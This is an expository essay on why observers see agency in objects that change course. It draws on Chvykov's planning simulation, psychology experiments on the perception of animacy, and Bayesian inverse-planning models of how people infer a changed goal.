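# Why observers attribute agency to a system that changes course: mistakes, hidden inputs and internal causes as rival explanations

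## The question and the example that raised it

To attribute agency to something is to explain its behavior by its goals and the information it has, rather than by the forces acting on it or a rule built into it. People routinely do this with each other, and also with animals, robots, computer programs and even plain shapes. Viewers of a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel told stories of fights and rescues about a few triangles and a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry uses this habit to introduce the philosophical problem of when such explanations are appropriate and when they are only a reflex.

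A change of course seems to be one trigger for the reflex to attribute agency. When a dot that has been heading steadily for a target stops and turns back, it can look as if the dot has changed its mind. The same turn could also come from a mistake, from something outside the dot that the observer did not see, or from a process inside it that is nothing like a decision. It is difficult to say which of these explanations the evidence favours, and whether any of them justifies calling the dot an agent.

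### Chvykov's moving point

A small computer simulation by the physicist Pavel Chvykov shows the problem in nearly its simplest form. Chvykov finished a doctorate at MIT in 2019 and, according to the Complexity Science Hub's profile page *Pavel Chvykov*, has since worked on several questions about complex systems, including the perception of animacy (the impression that a thing is alive). The simulation came out of a year he spent with a cognitive science group at MIT early in his doctorate. He and the group suspected that whether something looks like an agent depends on how far ahead it seems to plan. A ball rolling downhill can be explained without foresight, but a hiker who walks away from a hut to reach the bridge that leads to it seems to be planning ahead, so the hiker's behaviour should look like an agent's.

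Chvykov tested the idea on a point that moves left and right along a line. Every position on the line has a utility, a number for how good it is to be there. He drew utility upside down, so good positions appear as valleys. There are two valleys, one better than the other, with a hump between them. A program steers the point by searching for the plan, a path from the present up to some planning horizon, that earns the highest reward. A path earns more reward if it passes through positions of high utility and involves little acceleration.

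The second part is there for a reason. If the theory is that short plans look like objects and long plans look like agents, then a planner with almost no foresight had better move as physical objects do. A simple version of the reward shows how that comes about. Suppose the planner keeps recomputing the path *x*(*t*) over the next *T* seconds that maximises

∫ [*U*(*x*) − *c a*²] d*t*,

where *U* is utility, *a* is acceleration and *c* sets how heavily acceleration counts. For a small *T*, the acceleration at each moment works out as roughly

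*a* ≈ *k* [*U*′(*x*) + (2*T*/3) *U*″(*x*) *v*], with *k* = *T*²/4*c*,

where *v* is the point's velocity. The term *U*′ is the slope of the landscape, and an acceleration proportional to the slope is Newton's law for a particle in an energy landscape of that shape. The other term is a correction for looking slightly ahead. Near the bottom of a valley, *U*″ is negative, so the correction pushes against the motion, much as friction does. Chvykov reported both results for his planner: Newton's equations when the plan is very short, and extra damping as the plan begins to lengthen.

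In the video of the short-sighted planner, the point looks like a ball rolling about in the landscape, and nothing in its motion suggests a purpose.

For the next video, Chvykov started the point near the worse of the two valleys, so that it had to climb the hump to reach the better one, and gave it a planning horizon long enough to account for the benefit. The point climbed the hump, crossed it and settled in the better valley, smoothly and with no wasted movement. By the group's theory, it should now have looked like an agent. It still looked mechanical to Chvykov, and he concluded that planning ahead was apparently not what mattered.

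The remaining video was an accident. Chvykov's program found its plans by numerical optimisation, which makes small improvements to a candidate plan until no small change helps. This procedure can get stuck on a plan that is better than all similar plans but worse than some very different one. (Such a plan is called a local optimum, as is the worse valley in the landscape, but the two are separate.) This never happened with a short horizon, because a plan for only the next time-step involves very few choices. A long plan has many steps to set, so there are many more ways for it to be passable but wrong. The bad plans occurred mostly near decision points, where crossing the hump and staying put were almost equally good, and they made the point take a few steps in the wrong direction. Chvykov thought the point began to look alive exactly when it made these mistakes.

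This led him to hypothesize that people may see a thing as an agent rather than an object mainly because it can make mistakes. He suggested that this would also explain why a flawless performance can seem eerie, as when one imagines an ideal robot dancing ballet next to a human.

The evidence for this is thin. Chvykov called the insights preliminary and never developed or published the work as a study. He alone judged how the videos looked, and he had written the program and knew which clip contained the error. He also had no comparison clip in which the point made equally abrupt movements that were not errors, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a mistake from the effect of any sudden turn.

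A commenter on Chvykov's account agreed that the faltering point looked like an agent but did not see a mistake in its motion. In the commenter's description, the point starts out moving like a straightforward optimiser and then inexplicably "changes its mind", and this change makes it look like an agent. On this view, a mistake is only one possible explanation. The point might have received a new input that the viewer could not see, or something else might have been happening inside its "black box". Mistakes could then be a special case of a broader tendency to change behaviour for reasons that an observer cannot make out. Chvykov accepted the suggestion about unseen causes, though he doubted that a force inside the point would always make it look less like an automaton.

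The two of them had the same impression but explained it differently. Because we know how the program works, we can check the explanations against the facts, and they are compatible. The wrong steps were a mistake by the standard of the reward, and they also had an internal cause, a search that had stopped too early. The simulation contained no unseen input, but a viewer who had only the clip could not have ruled one out.

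### Agents, automata and what can go wrong with them

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that can act. Philosophers usually mean something narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard conception of agency as the capacity to act intentionally, typically for reasons. A definition based on explanation is more useful to an observer who has only behaviour to go on. On this definition, an agent is a system whose behaviour is best explained by goals it pursues using the information it has, while an automaton's behaviour is best explained by a fixed rule or physical forces, without reference to goals.

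Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made this contrast precise for a mechanical observer. They describe a "device", their word for an automaton, by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises, then ask which kind of description makes the observed behaviour more probable. A falling stone is classed as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, a neural network that maps board positions straight to moves, is entirely reactive, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than its long list of numerical weights. The label therefore depends partly on what the observer already knows and which explanations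 they can handle. Many philosophers would object that a system has beliefs and desires only if it has the right internal states, however well talk of goals predicts its behaviour.

A system changes course when it departs from the behaviour that its past led the observer to expect. This too depends on the observer. Someone who had stepped through Chvykov's code beforehand would have expected the wrong steps and seen no change of course. A change of mind is a change of course that the system produces by revising its own goal, plan or judgment.

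A mistake is a step that fails by the standard of the system's own goal. In a malfunction, the mechanism does not work as its design requires, which can happen even in a thing without goals. The philosopher David Oderberg, with Hill and other colleagues, examines this difference in living things in *To Err Is (Not Only) Human*. They give the example of an enzyme that binds to ethylene glycol, the poison in antifreeze. The enzyme does what enzymes of its kind do, so it does not malfunction, but it harms its organism, and they count that as an error. They also separate mistakes from failures: "Mistakes are things we do; failures are what simply happen to us." Trying to eat a rock is a mistake, but being hit on the head by one is not.

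This creates a difficulty for Chvykov's hypothesis. If a step is a mistake only relative to a goal, an observer cannot identify the mistake first and then infer the agent from it. The observer must at least guess at a goal before judging a leftward step to be wrong. So either the observer had already partly taken the point for an agent while it was moving smoothly, or the observer noticed something simpler than a mistake, such as the abruptness of the turn.

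The other two explanations depend on where the observer draws the system's boundary. A hidden input is a cause outside the system that the observer does not detect, such as a radio command to a robot or a scent that reaches a dog. An internal cause lies within the boundary and often works through an internal state, a condition that makes the same input produce different outputs at different times, such as hunger in an animal or a low battery in a machine. Moving the boundary can turn one into the other. If the observer counts the robot's remote operator as part of the system, the radio command becomes an internal cause.

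### Four changes that look alike from outside

When a system that has been heading for one place turns away from it, it may have found a new route to the same goal, which many writers have taken as the mark of a mind. The American psychologist William James (1918) compared iron filings with Romeo in *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook first published in 1890. Filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never go around it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he soon finds a way over it. Romeo can change his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and whether they reach the magnet depends on luck. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles, which stay trapped under an upturned jar of water, and a frog, which swims back down and out under the rim.

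James also gave an example that makes the test look less reliable. A frog with no brain but an intact spinal cord will wipe acid from its knee with the foot on that side. If that foot is cut off, many frogs first move the stump uselessly, then pause "as if for deliberation", and then wipe the spot with the other foot. Some physiologists of the time concluded that the spinal cord was intelligent. James left open whether they were right, although he adopted their criterion, the choice of means to an end, for his own book.

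The system may instead have taken up a new goal. In one trajectory that Orseau and colleagues constructed, an object on a grid seems to head for one balloon and then goes to another. If the observer's model of agents doesn't allow goal switches, much of the path looks grossly inefficient, and the object is easier to explain as a device. But if the model allows occasional switches, the same path is strong evidence of an agent.

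A person can also change course to correct an error while keeping the same goal. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, use the example of someone who leaves home without their keys. If they turn back after one step, the step was probably a slip, but if they get as far as the bus stop, they more likely made a bad plan and have only just noticed. In either case, to an onlooker who does not know about the keys, the person seems to have set out for the bus and then changed their mind.

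A system that changes course may also never have had a goal. An object that drifts aimlessly will sometimes move towards a target for a while by chance, and its later turn away doesn't mean it has abandoned a goal. Orseau and colleagues let their object take 100 random steps and found that neither the agent description nor the device description fitted well. The device description came out ahead, with a probability of 0.92, but only because it fitted slightly less badly.

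Chvykov's faltering point could fit all of these interpretations for a second or two. It could be backing up to get a run at the hump, giving up on the far valley, correcting a false start, or just jittering. The interpretations differ in whether the point has a goal and whether that goal stayed the same, and an observer can't see either from the turn alone.

### Three ways to predict a machine

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies for predicting what a system will do, using the example of a person playing chess against a computer. From the physical stance, the player predicts the computer's behavior from its physical condition and the laws of nature. This would be hopelessly laborious for a whole game, but it is the only stance from which the player can predict a malfunction ("it won't work with all that flood water in it"). From the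 design stance, the player ignores the physical details and assumes that each part will do its job, so a player who knows the program can follow its instructions to the next move. From the intentional stance, the player ignores the program as well, credits the computer with goals and information, and expects the move that is most rational given them. Dennett considers the choice among stances pragmatic, so a player may treat the computer as a rational opponent during the game and as a physical object when it breaks.

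The intentional stance predicts what a rational system would do, so it fails when a system's design is less than optimal and the system does something else. Treating Chvykov's point as a rational planner perfectly predicts the clip in which it crosses smoothly, but gets the clip in which it falters wrong. Yet the point looked like a living agent in the faltering clip.

Dennett's remarks on failed predictions partly explain this. When people do something unexpected, he observed, we first suppose that they had not heard or seen something, or that they cared about different things than we had thought, rather than doubt their rationality. On that account, an observer considers unusual information or an altered goal well before a mistake. Dennett was describing common habits and ran no experiment, but the commenter's reply to Chvykov fits his description rather well. Chvykov had already explained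 that the optimiser had settled on a poor plan and that the wrong steps were mistakes. The commenter still saw a change of mind in the motion, and suggested an unseen input as one possible cause.

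## What in an object's motion makes people see an agent

Chvykov judged his own clips, and none showed the point turning abruptly without making an error. Psychologists have made many comparisons that include error-free turns, using simpler displays and viewers who did not know what to look for. They have found that an object can look alive after a sudden turn even when it has no goal and so cannot have made a mistake.

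Heider and Simmel's film of moving shapes cannot show which movements make viewers see an agent, because so much happens in it at once. According to Parovel's review of later research, *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* (2023), viewers called the shapes aggressive, shy or brave. But the scenery also influenced what viewers saw. Gelman, Durgin and Kaufman (1995) point out in *Distinguishing Between Animates And Inanimates* that viewers would be unlikely to talk of people chasing each other in and out of a house if the film did not include a square with an opening.

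In the 1940s, the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte studied how people perceive the motion of two squares. If one square moves up to another and stops, and the other sets off at once, people see the first knock the second away. The impression disappears if the second square waits for more than about 140 milliseconds. If the second square leaves at about twice the speed of the first, it sometimes seems to move under its own power. When later researchers made the second square leave before the first arrived, viewers said it was running away. A small change in timing or speed can therefore make an object's movement seem to be caused by the object itself instead of by something outside it.

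### One turn on an empty screen

In 2000, Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman reduced the display to a single object on a blank background. The object moved in a straight line at a constant speed, changed its speed and direction at the same moment, and continued in a new straight line. They told viewers it was a particle under a microscope and asked them to rate it from 1 (definitely not alive) to 7 (definitely alive).

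The object looked more alive the more it sped up and the more sharply it turned. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) reports that a short line looked less alive if it kept its old orientation after changing direction than if it turned to point along its new path. A circle, which cannot visibly rotate, also looked less alive than a shape that could rotate, even on the same path.

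This is close to the comparison that Chvykov lacked. Tremoulet and Feldman's object had no goal, so its turn was not a mistake, but the turn still made it look more alive. Chvykov's faltering point could therefore have looked alive partly because it moved suddenly. Tremoulet and Feldman's experiment does not rule out that mistakes also contribute, because none of its displays contained one. Viewers may also have imagined a goal, since according to Parovel they often described the object as heading for something off the screen.

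### The same turn next to an obstacle

Tremoulet and Feldman (2001), in *Motion, context and animacy*, showed viewers a white circle that moved across a dark field for three quarters of a second and changed velocity once. The field also contained a stationary white rectangle that might explain the turn. When the circle had just reached the rectangle before changing velocity, viewers tended not to see the change as the intentional movement of a living thing. But if the circle turned and headed straight for the rectangle, they tended to give it high animacy ratings.

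In the "Bounce" displays, the circle left the rectangle along the path that physics predicts, and in the "Skew" displays it did not. The result was the same for both. If viewers were checking the circle's motion against the laws of mechanics, they should have found the wrong rebound as strange as a turn in empty space. People seem to check only whether something was there that could have caused the turn.

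Three further experiments in Tremoulet and Feldman's (2006) *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality* support this reading. They first added a stationary dot to the display. Observers rated the object as more alive when the dot lay on its path, apparently because the object seemed to be reacting to the dot. Ratings fell when the object seemed to get its new motion from hitting a rectangular "paddle", whether the paddle was still or moving. These effects were statistically reliable, though Parovel describes them as small.

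This evidence suggests that an object looks less alive when viewers attribute its turn to a visible outside cause rather than to agency. An outside cause they cannot see would not have this effect, so a circle deflected by a hidden magnet in an empty field would have looked just as alive as one that turned by itself.

### A fly or a leaf

Real animals rarely move in two straight lines. Schultz and Bülthoff (2013), in *Parametric animacy percept evoked by a single moving dot mimicking natural stimuli*, designed a dot that moves for 3.3 seconds and can resemble either a fly or a leaf in the wind, depending on one number, *β*. Leaving aside units and a final rescaling of the speed, its motion follows

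direction = (0.61 + 1.22*β*)(*s*₁ + *s*₂) + (0.002 + 0.01*β*) *n* + (1.1 − *β*) *w*

speed = *m* + (1.1 − *β*) *g*

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are slow, regular swings in direction, *n* is smoothed random noise, and *m* is a constant speed. The terms *w* and *g* are the effects of seven randomly timed gusts of wind on direction and speed. Raising *β* from 0 to 1 triples the weight of the swings and cuts the weight of the gusts to one eleventh. The dot, which the wind knocks about when *β* is 0, seems to wander by itself when *β* is 1.

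Of 56 viewers, 38 called the fly animate significantly more often than the leaf. Five did the reverse, and did so again in a second experiment. Across all viewers, judgments of life rose gradually as *β* increased.

The leaf did not look more alive than the fly, even though it moves more abruptly, with a sudden burst of speed at each gust. Abruptness alone therefore doesn't explain why things look alive, and neither does average acceleration, which did not differ reliably between the settings. Observers seem to respond to whether the changes in motion look like the work of an outside force, which fits the results with the paddle.

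This evidence has limits. Schultz and Bülthoff adjusted the equations by eye until the dot looked right to them and several colleagues, so their experiment shows that most strangers share their impression, but not which term in the equations produces it. They also told viewers that half of the objects were animate. After the same instruction, 14 other people wrote a sentence about each dot. Most of their descriptions suggested something animate even near the leaf end, although the fly drew more such descriptions.

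### Infants and shadows

Infants seem to connect irregular movement with animals before they can talk. Träuble, Pauen and Poulin-Dubois (2014), in *Speed and direction changes induce the perception of animacy in 7-month-old infants*, showed 35 infants an animal and a vehicle, such as a dog and a truck, that cast identical shadows behind a translucent screen. One shadow then crossed the display. It either moved straight ahead at a constant speed or changed speed four times and made three turns of about 45 degrees, always facing the way it was going. Finally, another screen slid aside to reveal either the animal or the vehicle.

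Researchers usually take a longer look as a sign that an infant did not expect what it saw. These infants looked for 4.5 seconds on average when the object did not match the movement (for example, a truck after the irregular path) and 3.2 seconds when it did. Thirty of the 35 looked longer when the two did not match. Another 24 infants, who had not seen the pictures beforehand, gave similar results.

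The irregular path combined changes in speed, direction and orientation, so the experiment cannot show which of them the infants used. It also does not show that the infants thought the shadow wanted anything, since they may only have learned that dogs move less steadily than trucks. Träuble and colleagues leave open whether the infants matched movement to object by perception alone or by something more like thought.

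### The hidden energy argument

The best-known explanation of why a turn should look alive is a hypothesis that the psychologist Stewart put forward in the early 1980s. It holds that people see an object as inanimate when it moves as Newton's laws lead them to expect and as animate when it does not. Scholl and Tremoulet (2000), in *Perceptual causality and animacy*, speak of a "hidden energy" inside such objects. One can set out the reasoning as an argument:

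1. An object with no energy source of its own changes speed or direction only when something outside acts on it.
2. This object changed speed or direction, and nothing outside acted on it.
3. So it has an energy source of its own.
4. Things with their own energy source are alive.
5. So this object is alive.

No one thinks viewers go through these steps consciously. Scholl and Tremoulet suggest that vision recovers causes and social relations in much the same way that it works out the three-dimensional shape of objects.

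The reasoning has two weak steps. Premise 2 is false if a hidden input acted on the object, and an observer can only rule out visible ones. Premise 4 is false of a wind-up car, which has an internal cause of motion but is not alive. "Newtonian violation" is also a loose name, because animals obey Newton's laws just as stones do. A running dog, for example, speeds up by pushing against the ground. Its motion violates only the viewer's expectation, which is based on the forces they can see.

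The hypothesis might still describe what people see, since people can follow a bad argument, and some findings suggest that it does. Parovel reports that dots moving up a screen look animate more often than dots moving down at the same speed. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding biological motion through the lens of animate motion processing*, a review covering humans and other animals, that the difference disappears when the screen lies flat. We would expect this pattern if viewers are sensitive to signs of energy, since an object needs energy to climb but not to cross a table top. Similarly, a disc that seems to gain energy as it bounces can look as if it is jumping, particularly if this happens several times.

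Stewart's own data are less favourable to the hypothesis. She asked 21 students what came to mind as they watched a small ball move around a screen, and Gelman and colleagues later analysed the answers. Nobody described an ordinary collision as animate movement, and a ball that stopped and started repeatedly attracted the most animate descriptions, as the hypothesis predicts. But only 20 per cent gave an animate description of a ball that started moving by itself, and only 25 per cent of a ball that followed an upward curve, though both should have been clear cases. Saxe, Xiao and colleagues (2004), in *A region of right posterior superior temporal sulcus*, also note that fewer than half of observers explain such "violations" by intentions.

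In another of Stewart's displays, the ball approached a wall and turned away without touching it. She expected people to see an animal avoiding the wall, but they mostly saw something inanimate. Many noted that the ball had missed the wall, or suggested that an invisible barrier or an electromagnetic force had turned it. One person thought his eyes were playing tricks on him. Gelman and colleagues think the angle explains these responses, because the ball left at the same angle at which it had arrived, as a ball does after a collision but an animal seldom does. The viewers who suggested a barrier or a force were attributing the change of course to a hidden input rather than an agent.

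Few people mention life here, whereas Tremoulet and Feldman's viewers gave higher ratings to sharper turns, probably because of the question they were asked. Tremoulet and Feldman asked how alive the object looked, which invites viewers to compare one turn with another. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* (Schlottmann, Cole and colleagues, 2013) draws the same contrast. Adults call a self-starting shape more animate than a pushed one when asked to compare them, but they do not bring up life or intentions when they only describe such displays.

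Instructions can also change the answers. Stewart told ten more students that everything on the screen was a person or an animal, and another ten that everything was an inanimate object such as a ball. Both groups could usually comply. The first group could explain a ball that simply stopped as someone's mother pausing outside a shop, and the second could explain one with several accelerations as something the wind was blowing about. Students had more trouble seeing collisions as animate or repeated accelerations as inanimate. Gelman and colleagues argue that instructions like these would not change a visual illusion, so people must be interpreting the motion in light of possible causes.

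Defenders of the perceptual view can reply that the students' descriptions changed but what they saw did not. Parovel, who favours that view, argues more generally that ratings and free descriptions cannot separate seeing from rapid reasoning afterwards. This is a fair objection to Gelman and colleagues, but it applies equally to the ratings that support the hidden energy hypothesis.

A weaker version of the hypothesis still holds: signs of internal energy, especially repeated ones, make an object look more alive but do not determine whether people see it as alive. Chvykov's smooth clip also counts against the stronger version. The point climbed a hump with nothing pushing it, which a passive ball could not do, yet it still looked mechanical to him.

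### Starting by oneself is not enough

Schlottmann and colleagues tested a related assumption, that people see social behaviour when an object starts to move by itself. They showed clips of a red and a green square to children aged three to eight and to adults, who chose the picture that best fitted each clip. The pictures showed a man pushing a cart, chasing someone, or standing still while someone else walked by.

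In some clips, the green square was already moving when it came into view with the red square behind it, so viewers couldn't tell whether it had started by itself or the red square had hit it. They still mostly chose the chase, though adults were less inclined to when the squares crossed the whole screen. In other clips, the green square visibly started by itself, but the red square then caught up and touched it, and most people chose pushing. Seeing the green square start by itself was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for viewers to see a chase.

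Schlottmann and colleagues reviewed studies of infants and found much the same for goals. A single self-started movement is neither necessary nor sufficient for infants to see a goal. Self-started motion does seem to work as a sign of agency when it is repeated and exaggerated, with long pauses and reversals of direction. The reversals are changes of course, but they come together with the pauses and repetition, so the effect may not be due to the reversals alone.

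Self-starting may matter more for attention. Parovel describes an experiment in which newborns preferred to look at an object they had seen start moving by itself, but the preference disappeared when the display left out the start. This preference could be an early step towards recognising living things, but a newborn's gaze is weak evidence of whether it sees a goal.

### Why a detour can reveal a goal

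The developmental psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra offer a different account of what infants look for, which they call teleological because it explains actions by their purposes. On this account, an infant relates an action to a goal and to the physical obstacles in the way, and expects the action to be the most efficient one available. The infant doesn't need to think about beliefs or desires, an ability that Gergely and Csibra place later in development.

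In their best-known test, infants watched a shape go around a barrier to reach another shape. The experimenters then removed the barrier and showed two endings. In one, the shape repeated its now unnecessary detour. In the other, it took a new, straight path to its target. If infants expect things to move as they did before, the straight path should surprise them. But if they understood the detour as a way around the barrier, they should expect the straight path and find the detour odd. Torabian and Grossman use the experiment to illustrate this principle of rational action.

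Csibra, Gergely and their colleagues also proposed that infants under a year old are limited to explanations of this kind. Torabian and Grossman describe a later puppet experiment that counts against this. Ten-month-olds preferred a puppet that gave another puppet access to its favourite toy, but only if the helper had earlier seen which toy that was. The infants seemed to consider what the helper knew as well as what it did.

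According to the hidden energy argument, a turn is a sign of life when nothing around the object explains it. Gergely and Csibra's teleological account instead treats a turn as a sign of a goal when it is an efficient response to the surroundings. A rectangle on the screen can therefore count for or against agency. If an object hits the rectangle and changes direction, the rectangle looks like the cause of the turn, which counts against agency. If the object goes around it and continues towards a target, the rectangle looks like the object's reason for turning, which counts in favour. William James's Romeo climbing the wall is an example of the second case.

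The teleological account explains less when a turn serves no visible purpose, as in Tremoulet and Feldman's empty field. It also fits Chvykov's clips poorly, if we take it to predict what looks alive. The smooth crossing was an efficient way to reach the better valley, but it was the faltering point that looked alive, even though it wasted effort.

### Looking alive and having a goal

This difficulty is smaller if people judge whether something looks alive separately from whether it has a goal. A tree is alive, but we don't usually explain its movement in the wind by what it wants, and a guided missile pursues a target without being alive. Viewers might have seen Chvykov's smooth point as lifeless but having a clear goal, like the missile, though he did not ask anyone both questions.

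Parovel finds that many papers use "animacy" and "intentionality" interchangeably. Shen and colleagues distinguish the impression that something is alive from the impression that it is an intentional agent in control of what it does, and think the second may depend more on social reasoning. Tremoulet and Feldman, by contrast, concluded from their 2006 experiments that ratings of how alive an object seems follow judgments of intention, and that seeing something as alive may even require crediting it with some minimal mental capacity.

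Brain imaging gives some weak support for separating the perception of animacy from the perception of intention. Saxe and colleagues proposed that a region towards the back of the right temporal lobe helps to represent other people's intentional actions. Shen and colleagues describe a later study in which viewers watched a single dot that varied in six steps from inanimate to animate. A region in the right parietal lobe responded more strongly when people saw the dot as animate, and the temporal region did not seem to be involved. Shen and colleagues think the results could differ because a dot has no limbs or posture to interpret. They also say that researchers still know little about how the features of motion combine to produce an impression of life.

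Experiments on chasing suggest that the same irregularity can have opposite effects on whether an object looks alive and whether it appears to have a goal. In work that Parovel reviews, viewers searched a crowd of moving discs for a "wolf" that was following a "sheep", while the experimenters varied how far the wolf's heading could stray from the direct line to the sheep. When it could stray by more than 30 degrees, viewers no longer detected the chase, although the wolf was still in pursuit. Tremoulet and Feldman's single object, by contrast, looked more alive the further it turned from its original path. The displays differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but an erratic path can evidently hide a goal that a straighter one would reveal. A few wrong steps might therefore make Chvykov's point look more alive but its goal harder to identify.

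## How observers infer that a goal has changed

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) open *Action understanding as inverse planning* with a woman who is walking down a street when she suddenly stops, turns and runs back the way she came. They offer three explanations. She may still be heading for her original destination, but by an erratic path. She may have changed her mind about where to go. Or she may have finished an errand that the observer did not notice, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying off to do something else. The woman is clearly an agent, so the case is about how an observer infers her goal from her turn.

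### Planning in reverse

A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer sees what someone did and has to work back to the goal, which Baker and colleagues call inverse planning. Many goals fit any short stretch of behaviour, so the observer can only say which are more probable. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

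The last term is the prior, the probability the observer gave each goal before seeing any movement. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of these movements for someone who had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for every possible goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

To calculate the likelihood, the observer needs a theory of how agents act. In this theory, each step carries a small penalty until the agent reaches its goal, so the best route is the shortest. The agent tends to take the best step but doesn't always. Its chance of choosing an action is proportional to exp(*βV*), where *V*, the value of the action, is minus the total penalty expected in getting to the goal that way. The parameter *β* sets how deterministic the agent is. The agent moves at random when *β* is 0 and almost never leaves the shortest path when *β* is very high.

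Baker and colleagues built three models on this basis, which differ in the goals they allow:

- In M1, the agent has one goal and keeps it until it gets there. The woman's turn can then only be noise, so she must have a low *β*.
- In M2, the goal can change, and *γ* is the chance that it does so after any given action. This model can explain the turn as a change of mind.
- In M3, the agent can have a subgoal on the way to its final goal, with probability *κ*. This model covers the unseen errand.

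They compared these with a simple heuristic, H, under which the goal is whatever the agent last moved towards. H is the same as M2 with *γ* set to 1, so earlier movements carry no information about the present goal. As soon as the woman turns, H implies that she wants something in her new direction, however long she had been walking the other way.

### How many steps make a change of mind

A simpler version of the woman's walk shows how these explanations compete. Suppose she is going either to a station ahead of her or to an office behind her. A step towards her goal leaves her two steps closer to it than a step away would, so she is *e*^(2*β*) times as likely to step towards it. With *β* = 1, she steps towards her goal 88% of the time and away from it 12% of the time.

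Suppose a woman walks towards the station and then starts back towards her office. If she still wants to reach the station, each step back is noise, with a probability of only 0.12. If she now wants to reach the office, each step back has a probability of 0.88, but the observer must also assume that her goal changed at that moment, which has a probability of *γ* = 0.01. One step back multiplies the odds of a changed goal by 7.4, which is too little to overcome the initial odds of 99 to 1 against it. Two steps multiply the odds by 55, so noise is still almost twice as probable as a changed goal. Three steps multiply them by about 400, which makes a changed goal four times as probable as noise.

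If she walks steadily (*β* = 2), two steps back are enough to favour a change of mind, but if she walks less steadily (*β* = 0.5), it takes five. A turn is therefore better evidence of a new goal in someone who had been walking straight than in someone who had been weaving.

The errand is harder to rule out. If she had always meant to go to the office but first wanted to post a letter at the spot where she turned, every step was efficient, and her path is exactly as probable as if she had changed her mind. The observer can only use priors to choose between the two explanations. This is an instance of the wider problem that behaviour alone cannot establish an agent's goals.

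An observer also has to work out how steadily the agent heads for its goal. Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, estimate both this and the current goal from the agent's path, and have tested their method on a flying robot and a four-legged one. They note that many earlier methods assume the target keeps a single goal. In their method, noise and a change of goal are rival explanations for each departure from the shortest route.

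Some methods for inferring a change of goal don't account for noise in a person's actions, such as mistakes. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps a person cook and tracks which recipes they could be following. If someone making a salad picks up chocolate, and no recipe the robot knows combines chocolate with any of the sets of earlier actions it is tracking, the robot infers that the person has switched to another dish. This helps it decide which earlier steps still matter. But it would make the same inference if the person had picked up the chocolate by mistake.

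The same reasoning may explain why the commenter on Chvykov's simulation saw a change of mind. An observer who has watched a point move smoothly will assume that it moves very steadily, so a few steps the wrong way are too improbable to dismiss as noise, and a new goal explains them better. The inference would be sensible but wrong in this case, because the point's goal never changed.

### Aliens in a maze

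Baker and colleagues tested their models against viewers' judgments in three experiments. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average judgments.

| | M1: one goal | M2: changing goal | M3: subgoal | H: last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Experiment 2: earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Experiment 3: next path | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

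In the first experiment, 16 people watched clips of a small circle moving across a grid and leaving a trail. The letters A, B and C marked its possible goals, with A in the upper right corner and B in the lower right. A wall rose from the bottom edge and was either solid or had a gap in it. Each of the 99 clips stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

All the models did fairly well because they made similar predictions on most clips. Their predictions differed on clips in which the circle went around the wall even though the wall had a gap. By the tenth step, the circle's latest moves fitted A and B equally well, but viewers thought A almost twice as likely, since a circle heading for B would have saved time by using the gap. H does not predict this because it leaves out the earlier part of the path. In some clips, the circle then turned towards B, and viewers immediately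 switched to B. M1 still rated A more likely because it weights old and new evidence equally. M2 correctly predicted both the initial preference for A and the switch to B.

In the second experiment, 16 new viewers saw each of the same paths in full, then rated which goal the circle "had in mind" at an earlier point. M1 and M3 predicted these ratings poorly because they assume one final goal for the whole path. They therefore predict the same goal at every point, whereas people's ratings changed along the way.

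This is good evidence that people can think of a circle as having had one goal and then another, but weaker evidence that they do so unprompted, because asking what the circle had in mind at a certain moment suggests that its goal might have changed. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have encouraged such answers. They had also told these viewers that scientists were not sure how the creatures decided where to go. The value of *γ* that best fitted the answers rose from 0.25 in the first experiment to 0.65 in the second, and *β* fell from 2 to 0.5. With different questions and instructions, people treated the same paths as those of a noisier agent that changed its goal more readily.

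Baker and colleagues describe the first of these values of *γ* as low and take it to mean that people expect goals to persist. It is low compared with H, but an agent with a 25% chance of changing its goal after every step would keep the same goal for ten steps only about 6% of the time. The fitted value is probably best read as a measure of how quickly viewers discounted old evidence, rather than their considered view of how often people change their minds.

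### When the detour happens again

M3 did no better than M1 in the second experiment, but the third was a fairer test of it. In that experiment, 23 people watched the same circle take up to four paths to a single visible goal. They then judged whether, from a new starting point, it would go directly to the goal or pass through a particular square on the way.

People expected the circle to detour through the square again if it had done so from several starting points. They did not expect this if its earlier paths had bent only to get around a wall, or if the bends had been in different places. Longer detours convinced them more than short ones. M3 predicted these judgments closely, but M2 did not, because it treats each detour as an arbitrary change of goal and so predicts more arbitrary changes.

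An observer may therefore see a single turn as a change of mind but a series of similar turns as part of a plan. If the woman ran back from the same corner every morning, an observer would start to look for a reason to go there, such as a mailbox. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) later extended the approach to infer how many subgoals an agent has and what they are, and again predicted people's judgments well.

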